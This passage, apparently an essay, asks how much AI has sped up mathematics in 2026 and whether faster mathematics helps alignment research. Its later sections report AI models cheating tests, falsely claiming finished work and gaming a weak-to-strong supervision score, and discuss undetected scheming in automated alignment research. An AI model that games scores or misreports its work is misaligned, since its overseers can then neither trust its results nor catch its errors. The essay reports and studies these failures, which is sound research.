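Nate Soares of MIRI built a toy model of such a project in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains that take 25 years each, however many people help. There is just enough time to finish the chains if AI arrives in 26 years, but not if it arrives in 24, even if the other 900 person-years are complete. Soares used the model to argue against alignment research that also makes AI more capable, because it leaves less calendar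 time for the chains.

In the toy model, people can do nine tenths of the research in parallel, but the remaining tenth sets the finishing date. One commenter's suggested new title for the post, "Most AI Alignment research is not parallelizable", therefore doesn't fit the model.

Soares thought the study of how existing models behave was the easiest work to divide among many people, since they can make observations at the same time, and that work that needs the right concepts was the hardest. In the worst case, he thought, such work has to wait for a new generation who grow up with a half-finished framework and are young enough to replace it. He believed this was common, based on his reading of the history of quantum physics and parts of mathematics. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a later question on LessWrong, cites two more of his examples, Einstein's general relativity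 and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

Another commenter objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering does go faster with more people, as it has in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. Once someone invents a framework, many engineers could develop it in parallel. Whoever is right about alignment as a whole, the mathematician wants to speed up theory, which both sides accept is highly serial.

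A simple formula gives the effect of AI labour on Soares's model. Let W be the total work in person-years, D the length of the longest chain in years, n the number of workers, and v how fast each one works compared with a person. However well they organise themselves, the project takes at least

the larger of W / (n × v) and D / v

Here W is 1,000 and D is 25. Forty people can finish in 25 years if four of them work on the chains and the other 36 each complete five of the shorter pieces. Replacing them with 4,000 copies of an AI that works at human speed saves no time, because D / v is still 25 years. But 40 copies that work ten times as fast finish in two and a half years, because they complete every step of each chain faster.

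The economist Phil Trammell draws a similar distinction for AI research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He explains that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes something like faster chips. Mathematics involves few long experiments, so waiting for them to finish matters less there.

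Trammell's other concern, coordination, applies to mathematics too. A million AI researchers are only useful if they try different things and build on one another's results. Copies of a single model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with all the information the others have. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain, after which progress may depend on finding better ways to divide the work. Nobody knows how large the gain would be. Trammell proposes giving one research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

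Copies help most when a problem needs many independent attempts. Suppose a mathematician tries one approach every six months, and each has a 5% chance of working. A solution then takes ten years on average. A hundred copies have a 99% chance of finding a solution in the first six months if they try a hundred independent approaches, but a 5% chance if they all try the same one.

Enough copies of an AI could produce ten times as many theorems and solve many old problems much sooner, even if none of them thinks faster than a person. But developing a theory sooner when it depends on a long chain of new concepts requires faster thinking, or better thinking that takes fewer steps. Hilton's imagined AI would be fast enough for the proofs in that chain, but it would have to wait wherever people needed to understand one result before choosing the next. Ord's interview with Wiblin adds that many scientific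 breakthroughs depend on mental processing during sleep and breaks, which nothing speeds up.

How much AI can speed up a theory therefore depends on how much of the longest chain it can automate. If AI does 99% of the total work but people still have to do half of the longest chain, the theory will take at least half as long as it would without AI.

### Choosing what to prove

Deciding what to prove is one of the steps most likely to still need people. A commenter on Hilton's forecast had the impression from some mathematicians that new ideas are a bigger bottleneck than proofs, and added that ideas are much harder to verify. Ord told Wiblin that there are infinitely many true mathematical statements, so someone has to pick out the interesting ones. People studied geometry for thousands of years before anyone asked, in the 19th century, how many corners a four-dimensional cube has. Ord is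 more impressed by a new branch of mathematics than by a difficult theorem, and in July 2026 he thought AI hadn't shown any ability to invent new branches.

Suppose choosing questions and inventing concepts takes up 20% of the longest chain. If AI can't speed up this part, the overall speed-up can't exceed a factor of 5, however fast the proofs become.

AI may learn to do this too. Wiblin expected it to happen soon, and Ord replied that it might. Irving told 80,000 Hours that skills without clear right answers lag behind checkable ones, but probably not by years. He expects companies to keep collecting better data and to gradually extend training from easily checked tasks to harder ones, though he accepts that this could take a decade.

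Opinion among mathematicians was also changing quickly. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (August 2026), by a mathematician in Madrid, reported that seven weeks earlier mathematicians had been saying that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. Since then, a mathematician had won a Fields Medal and left academia for OpenAI on the same day, although this is weak evidence that AI can choose good questions.

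AI could learn some research taste from history by studying which definitions later mathematicians found useful. But there are few theories as important as calculus to learn from, and it can take decades to find out whether a new definition is good. A good definition often shortens known proofs or helps settle an old problem, and AI that proves theorems quickly could check for both without waiting decades. Getting better at proofs might therefore also make AI better at choosing definitions, at least when the new theory applies to existing problems.

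To do ten years of mathematics in one, AI wouldn't have to be nearly as good at choosing as at proving. If it does the proofs 100 times as fast and people still make all the choices, the work as a whole goes 4.8 times as fast. Doing the proofs 1,000 times as fast raises this only to 5.0, but keeping them at 100 and helping people choose three times as fast raises it to 13. If such AI were available today, the mathematician's theory would take twelve and a half months with help on the proofs alone, and four and a half with help on the choices as well.

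## How fast mathematics has moved since AI began proving theorems

If AI is already speeding up mathematics tenfold, the effect should be visible in public records, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems and note when someone solves one. METR looked for a speedup in mathematics, algorithms and computer security in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026. It checked whether the rate of public discoveries changed around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might first appear. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

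### METR's count up to August

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose most sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much less.

METR thought mathematics had probably sped up too, but found this harder to measure. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, researchers posted 377 papers in January and 743 in July on arXiv, a site for papers that journals haven't yet published. The monthly average in 2025 was 368. The increase in papers may overstate the increase in discoveries, partly because AI also makes papers quicker to write.

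METR therefore also checked five well-known lists of problems, the oldest being David Hilbert's from 1900. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from these lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, which concerns when polynomial functions of several variables can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude Fable found a counterexample. The other two came from a list of 100 problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro answered a question about sieves, ways of filtering whole numbers. OpenAI's Astra answered half of another question by constructing a non-sofic group, roughly an algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate.

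METR called this weak evidence of a speed-up. A fourth list, of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, none by AI and none since 2024. The problems on Hilbert's list and the seven Millennium Prize Problems are solved too rarely for a change in pace to show within a few months.

Progress in algorithms did not clearly speed up. METR followed seven measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the time needed to train a small language model, and the best proved limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. AI had contributed to two of the seven records, but no measure began improving much faster. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system cheaply improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, people may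 have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve algorithms, or AI may be worse at this kind of work. A speed-up in one field with easily checked results didn't guarantee a speed-up in another.

### The results since August

Most of the famous results are too recent for METR's count. The table lists the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who found it | Checking |
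|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Ten problems with no progress for a decade | OpenAI's Astra | Lean proof of each |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem: equations for fluid flow can break down | 10,000 OpenAI agents | Lean proof |
| 6 October | About 370 problems across mathematics, many only in part | An unnamed OpenAI model | Complete Lean proofs for 42% at release |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI's models | Lean proof |
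| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers | A startup's system running an Anthropic model | Lean proof and human experts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are spread | Alpöge and Claude | Lean proof only |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, on which calculations need enormous numbers of steps | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Lean proofs |
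| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem: a counterexample | An Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture: a counterexample | An unnamed OpenAI model | Lean proof of the main result |

OpenAI estimates that the ten August results cost less than $2,000 each in computing. They included the non-sofic group that METR had counted. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026) also lists a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and an improvement on a 1978 limit on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. People had a small role. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that humans used the model to turn its arguments into papers, and that the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

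People's contribution to the Navier–Stokes result is harder to judge. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached their solution in 88 hours, but notes that human research came before it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress with Alpöge that built on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. When AI finishes research that people spent years developing, the last step may be very fast even though the whole project goes only somewhat faster.

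OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, almost as many as mathematicians posted in combinatorics in all of July. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, 63% of them fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, which counts 377 problems, reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes result a month earlier had cost millions of dollars.

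The October release also included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side.

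Alpöge's timeline for the full proof begins with another OpenAI announcement made the same day and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and then being "far outpaced" by Claude. This is some evidence that AI can shorten a long chain of steps as well as make many attempts at once, although an expert guided it.

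A Lean proof settles whether a theorem is true but may not show anyone why. When the Lean community certified the Riemann proof on 21 November, two tools confirmed that it proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Lean doesn't check any accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof.

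The December result is similar. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the conjecture fails if there is even one "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The Lean proof shows that one exists, by a different route from the main paper. OpenAI's papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

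### Estimating the speed-up

Green's list is the best of METR's five for estimating a speed-up factor, because mathematicians had been solving its problems at a steady rate. They solved 13 of the 101 items METR counted in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026 there were three more solutions: the two involving AI, and one by Ma, Tang and Xu that METR doesn't credit to AI. The speed-up factor is the new yearly rate divided by the old one:

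(3 / 0.67) / (13 / 7) ≈ 2.4

If the half-solved problem counts as half, the factor is 2.0. With so few solutions, much of the apparent speed-up could be luck. At the old rate, eight months would bring 1.2 solutions on average, and the chance of three or more would be about one in eight. A 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 0.4 to 9, so Green's list up to August is consistent with no speed-up or with a roughly ninefold one.

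A longer list would reduce the role of luck, but the obvious one, Thomas Bloom's website of over a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, has poor dates. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years before anyone noticed. In a count by Willems, the number of solved problems later rose by 224, while the number still open went from 640 to 645 because the database grew by 229. METR's reconstruction shows a sharp increase in solutions by AI in 2026, as well as a rise in 2024 that METR can't explain.

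The October release allows a rougher estimate that includes some of the later results. Leech and colleagues report that it contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. If people solved those 500 at the rate they solved Green's, about 1.8% a year, they would solve nine a year, and 90 would take about ten years. Only 42% of the whole release had complete Lean proofs, and counting just that share of the 90 reduces the estimate to about four years.

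But important problems probably take people longer than the ones on Green's list. In the first 26 years of the Millennium Prize Problems, people solved one of the seven, or about 0.5% a year. At that rate, the 90 solutions would take people over 30 years. AI then solved two of the remaining six Millennium problems between 8 September and 20 November. By these estimates, AI has given mathematicians between four and thirty-odd years' worth of solutions to known problems in 2026, most of them since August.

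The same may not happen every year, because OpenAI's model tried problems that had accumulated over decades and solved the ones within its reach all at once. The next model will start with the problems this one failed to solve. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would solve about 99% of current questions by the end of 2026. The October model failed on more than 90% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried.

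### Which problems AI has solved

When OpenAI announced ten successes for Astra in August, it didn't say how many problems Astra had failed on. The October figures are more useful. About 370 results from 4,000 attempts is a success rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends a lot on which problems a company chooses.

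AI solved hundreds of these problems in a few months, which no group of people could have done, but the failures matter more to someone who needs a particular result. If a mathematician's theory depends on three hard theorems and AI has a 9% chance of proving each, the chance of getting all three is less than 1 in 1,000. The odds would be better if the theorems were easier than OpenAI's 4,000 problems or if the mathematician could manage with different ones, but AI can solve many problems across mathematics without solving the ones a given project needs.

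Some problems stay open because nobody works on them. Bloom thought modern methods might answer many of Erdős's more obscure questions. If an expert could have answered one of those in a month, AI saved a month of work, even if the question was fifty years old. OpenAI's test for the August problems was a decade without progress, which doesn't distinguish hard problems from neglected ones.

Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over 150 years, so neglect can't explain AI's proof of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that until then a sceptic could suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had often named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected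 it in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Even so, AI seems to have brought the proof forward by several years.

Companies also choose problems for publicity. Millions of dollars of computing went into a single Millennium problem, while AI had solved none of the problems on the computational geometry list by August. Estimates based on famous problems therefore overstate how much AI speeds up work on ordinary ones.

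First Proof, a test set by a group of mathematicians, avoided this difficulty by using steps from ordinary research. The group chose ten lemmas, small results used to prove a larger one, from its members' unreleased papers, and gave AI companies a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's system six, with some disagreement about one of the six. Each solved several that the other couldn't. Both success rates are much higher than 9%, and the problems are much closer to a mathematician's daily work. But the group had already decided what to prove and knew it was true.

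Every list has this last limitation, because a question has to be clearly stated before anyone can list it. Problems on Green's list could be solved ten times faster even if AI had never improved a definition.

### New theories and human understanding

"Ten years in one" could refer to three kinds of progress. AI has clearly sped up the production of theorems, though the number of combinatorics papers had only doubled by July. The record since August also supports a speed-up of around tenfold in solving known problems, at least for 2026 and for problems already stated precisely. There is no comparable evidence that new theories now arrive sooner.

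The closest candidates are ideas inside the proofs. The October paper on the zeta function contains a new sieve, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge says dozens of Claude's suggestions were astonishing, and gives one example, a replacement for a trick that works in a simpler setting but is hard to reproduce for whole numbers. That goes beyond routine technical work, but it is a way of answering an old question rather than a new branch of mathematics with questions of its own.

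A new theory could be hidden in the proof without anyone noticing. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. An attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 50 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 20 years. Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler, probably very soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years.

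In a July lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a major result no human could understand or explain was very close. It came four months later. Tao ranks AI results by how "digested" they are, and puts the Riemann proof among the least digested, which exist only in Lean. But Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through and understood the recent proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

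Solving problems faster than people can absorb the answers may slow the development of theory. Early in his career, William Thurston proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but he didn't explain his ideas well. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died out as a result, according to Understanding AI. Tao fears something similar on a larger scale, because people normally find new questions and methods while working on a hard problem. Before the October release, he wrote that large-scale harvesting of solutions was leaving whole fields "much less fertile". The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg was more relaxed about the release and hoped people would eventually find a lot of use for the results.

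AI can also help people absorb mathematics. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Finding a mistake is easier than explaining why a correct proof works, but a reader who can check a doubtful step in minutes has more time to understand the rest.

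### Whether the difference will last

Many mathematicians expect people to keep inventing theories while AI does more of the rest. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, predicted that mathematicians would supply new theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. Deng added that as AI improves, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail. That makes the prediction hard to refute, since mathematicians can reclassify any task AI learns as a technical detail.

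Jacob Tsimerman doubts that theory-building is a lasting exception. He told Understanding AI that people used to say AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win school competitions but would never do research. In August, Greg Burnham, who measures AI's abilities at the research group Epoch AI, thought the evidence was consistent both with AI hitting a ceiling at truly new ideas and with more training taking it past that point. The results since then show that any ceiling is higher than many people believed. But nearly all of these results answer questions that people had asked, so they don't show whether a ceiling exists.

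Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who often criticised exaggerated claims about AI, has changed his mind further than most. In March 2025 he gave Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to human experts. That July, he said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). Early in 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he still rated the open problems AI had solved about as hard as easier or medium-difficulty International Mathematical Olympiad questions. By February he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

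Litt conceded in August, after Astra's ten results, although AI had not yet met the terms. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he says he had assumed that an AI able to write one paper of that quality could write any other. Instead, its best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. AI still lacked many human skills, but was so far ahead in others that it could often do without the ones it lacked. He added that this might no longer be true in a year.

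Litt saw that AI lacked abilities mathematicians rely on, and wrongly concluded that it would need them to produce excellent research. The same mistake is possible about theory-building, because an AI might find good definitions without anything like a mathematician's judgement. Nobody has yet shown this working for a whole theory, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis within sixteen months of Litt's remark about it.

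## Whether faster mathematics speeds up alignment research

A tenfold speed-up in solving known problems helps the mathematician only if the theory of agents consists of known problems. The theory starts with the worry that some AI systems might stop people from switching them off. To turn it into something developers can use, the mathematician has to find the right question, define its terms, prove results and connect them to real systems.

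A researcher might ask when an agent would leave its off switch alone. Before there is a statement to prove, a mathematician has to define an agent and decide what counts as leaving the switch alone, including whether an agent that talks its owner out of ever pressing it counts. The theorem would still describe an idealised agent, and someone would have to find out whether a trained neural network is enough like one.

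AI that finds proofs directly reduces the time spent proving theorems. It also helps researchers improve definitions by showing what follows from them. For example, if an agent can lock its owner in a room and still satisfy the definition of leaving its off switch alone, the definition needs work. Proof-finding AI helps little with choosing the question, because a vague worry has no formal consequences to check. Connecting a theorem to real systems takes experiments and judgement about what the results mean. AI agents that write code can speed up the experiments.

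Suppose the theory takes 60 months, with 10 spent finding the question, 25 on the definitions, 15 on the proofs and 10 on connecting the theory to real systems. These figures are invented, and proofs would take a larger share in an established branch of mathematics.

| What AI speeds up | Time for the theory | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs 100 times | 45 months | 1.3 |
| Proofs 100 times, definitions 3 times | 28 months | 2.1 |
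| Proofs 100 times, definitions and connection 3 times | 22 months | 2.8 |

### A question that is not yet a mathematical problem

For over a century, mathematicians worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were false. For instance, the primes would be less evenly spread than expected. Now that AI has proved the hypothesis, the supposition is logically impossible, but the reasoning still seems sensible, while "If the hypothesis were false, 2 would be an odd number" still seems silly. Standard logic doesn't distinguish between the two, because it counts every "if" statement as true when the part after "if" is false.

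Researchers in agent foundations call reasoning from such suppositions counterlogical. An agent seems to need it to make decisions. A program with fixed code and inputs can only do one thing, but to choose well, it has to consider what would happen if it took actions that its code rules out.

Suppose a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and chooses by looking for proofs about what it would get from each. It finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid, and the "if" statement is true because the program never takes the $10. The program has therefore made the worse choice without making a logical mistake. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, shows that such a proof exists for some programs of this kind.

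Researchers still lack an account of which conclusions should follow from an impossible supposition. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion about how mathematicians are reacting to AI, describes counterlogicals as "nonexistent objects". Nobody can discover their properties by examining them, so listing the properties they ought to have requires philosophical progress. The commenter thinks progress is possible, but only if researchers find formal versions of the problem that are tractable and still relevant to AI.

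If someone proposed a list of properties, AI could check whether they contradict one another and whether the program would still take the $5. It might eliminate fifty bad lists in a week. These checks would not settle whether a surviving list describes how an agent should reason.

The same commenter thinks many of the field's better-defined questions are too hard. Agent foundations has involved proofs about programs since it began, and programs are so varied that little can be proved about them in general. Better AI may not help much here, because no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

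A mathematician in the discussion reports that Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of open problems, under eight research agendas, during work on a survey of mathematics for AI safety. The undergraduate who wrote about theory's "second chance" in 2024 wanted theorists to prepare something close to this. The mathematician calls the collection very much a work in progress, and it is unclear how many of the problems would make an AI system safer if solved.

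### A window for safety research

Yudhister Kumar argued on LessWrong in May 2026 that mathematical AI would nevertheless help safety more than capabilities, at least for a while. Kumar expected that by early 2027 an OpenAI model would find proofs for almost any well-specified problem more efficiently than anyone except perhaps a single expert on that problem. AI was also improving much faster at mathematics than at AI research. Kumar cited the AI Futures Project's median dates at the time of June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Between early 2027 and those dates, people's ability to verify and understand AI systems would grow faster than AI's ability to improve itself.

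The argument also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the methods that companies already use may be enough. Faster mathematics would help most if alignment is hard, because guarantees are then worth more and AI is making them easier to produce.

Kumar thought three shortages would limit how well people used this window: tools for writing specifications (precise statements of what a system should do), tools for getting useful proofs out of models, and organisations able to turn money into results. Kumar knew of almost nobody building anything that could convert $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. An AI model estimated total investment in the relevant organisations at $105–145 million, more than half of it from a single programme.

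On Kumar's dates, the window between the mathematics and a superhuman AI researcher would have lasted 15 to 21 months. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the mathematics arrived slightly early, if anything. But Kokotajlo's group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. If the group is right, no more than about thirteen months are left.

One reader replied that people don't know a systematic way to turn scientific or philosophical problems into mathematical ones, and that doing so is usually most of the work. Few precise mathematical problems have solutions that would excite economists or physicists, and the reader thought there were basically none whose solutions would help much with powerful AI. The reader added that finding one pivotal problem that could become tractable mathematics would be enough.

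Another reader imagined AI that is superhuman at everything in mathematics except finding good concepts. This weakness would be hard to notice, because such AI would seem able to answer any well-specified question. The main sign would be problems that AI failed to solve and people later solved. This reader thinks alignment needs better conceptual insight more than proof-based guarantees.

Kumar agreed about insight but expected quick proofs to speed up the search for it, since researchers could test the consequences of their definitions much sooner. Some problems, such as formalising the properties of minds, are still too far from mathematics for this to help much. Kumar's case is more convincing for problems closer to mathematics, such as breaking a neural network down into circuits (parts with recognisable functions), than for counterlogicals.

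Another point in the discussion was that, in some twenty years of deep learning, theory has hardly affected how people build large neural networks. One exception is muP, a way of choosing training settings on a small network that still work on a much larger one. A participant compared deep learning's progress with little help from theory to American economic growth, which averaged 2% a year for 150 years without growth economists directing it.

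This record partly supports Kumar. If theory rarely helps people build more capable AI, faster theory won't speed up capabilities much. But then someone has to explain why theory would help make the same networks safe. The reason given in the discussion was that developers can improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas a safety method has to work every time. That explains why safety needs theory more than capabilities do, but not why theorists would succeed where they have mostly failed before.

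Another objection was that some theory that is useless for capabilities now may become useful later. A full understanding of singular learning theory, which Timaeus applies to alignment, might lead to better training algorithms. If a theory shows what a model can't do, its developer also learns what to fix.

### Theory as a filter for automated research

Resolution has another reason to combine theory with AI labour. AI agents can produce much more research than people can read, so people need a way to discard the bad work. Resolution's founders think theory offers better filters. They say that for this purpose a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

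They want to use theory and experiments together, because each can catch false progress that the other misses. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and an experimental test passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Then 90 of the 270 ideas that pass are good. If those 270 then go through a theoretical check that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 81 of the 117 that pass are good, so the share of good ideas rises from 33% to 69%. If both checks pass the same bad ideas, the second check removes none of the bad ideas that remain.

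Resolution's founders don't expect a proof to settle whether a real system is safe, because their theories will describe toy versions of it. One of their aims is to prove that, with enough training time and data, a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. Researchers have proved theorems of this kind for some simpler learning algorithms. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. That last step is still slow, experimental work, even if AI finds the proofs quickly.

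The founders also admit that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They write that current models have worse judgement than the best human researchers about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They hope to train models on experts' decisions. They expect that at first people and AI will build up a large body of work together, as programmers do with coding agents, rather than leaving a model to work through a list of problems alone. They are not confident that any of this will work in time.

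### Errors that human judges miss

Much of that doubt comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, are among Resolution's founders. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does research on aligning the next. Before releasing a new generation, researchers estimate the chance that it is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

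Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those that people judge badly in consistent ways. Deciding what an experiment on today's model implies about a much more capable one is probably one of them. If developers train AI on human judgments of such tasks, it learns to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining errors will be the ones people tend to miss.

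AI also makes mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, it might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may have to hurry through a lot of work, and some future arguments may be impossible for people to follow. Current models already cheat and misreport what they have done. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. People can catch many of these errors today, but may miss them when tasks are harder to check.

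Papers that are each correct can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance near 33%. AI agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

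In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the 19th century that light travelled through an invisible ether, and they gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. That mistake was harmless, but an overoptimistic safety estimate could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

The argument has mixed implications for theoretical research. Lean catches errors in proofs, so the errors that remain will be in the definitions and in claims about real systems. Kumar likewise expects most bad AI-written mathematics to come from specifications that don't match what people meant. Ten times as many theorems could mean ten times as many definitions for people to judge. But Bowkis and colleagues also say a safety estimate is simpler to put together when it depends on fewer pieces of evidence. If one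 theorem could replace a hundred related experiments, people would have far less to judge, though they would need to judge the theorem's assumptions very carefully.

They give no estimate of how common undetected errors would be. Human researchers make such errors too, and nobody has yet compared them with AI on a long alignment project.

### What AI researchers have done with a clear score

AI agents have already done well on alignment problems that a computer can score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described the first experiment, which was on weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the weak model represents people who have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

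Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 total hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had seen. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That was a single trial of one idea, but it suggests that the agents had partly exploited quirks of the small models they were given.

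The agents needed some direction, but not much. Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, all nine soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their work badly.

Some agents tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but ran the code and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

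A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each method they proposed, the agents could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, but they weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

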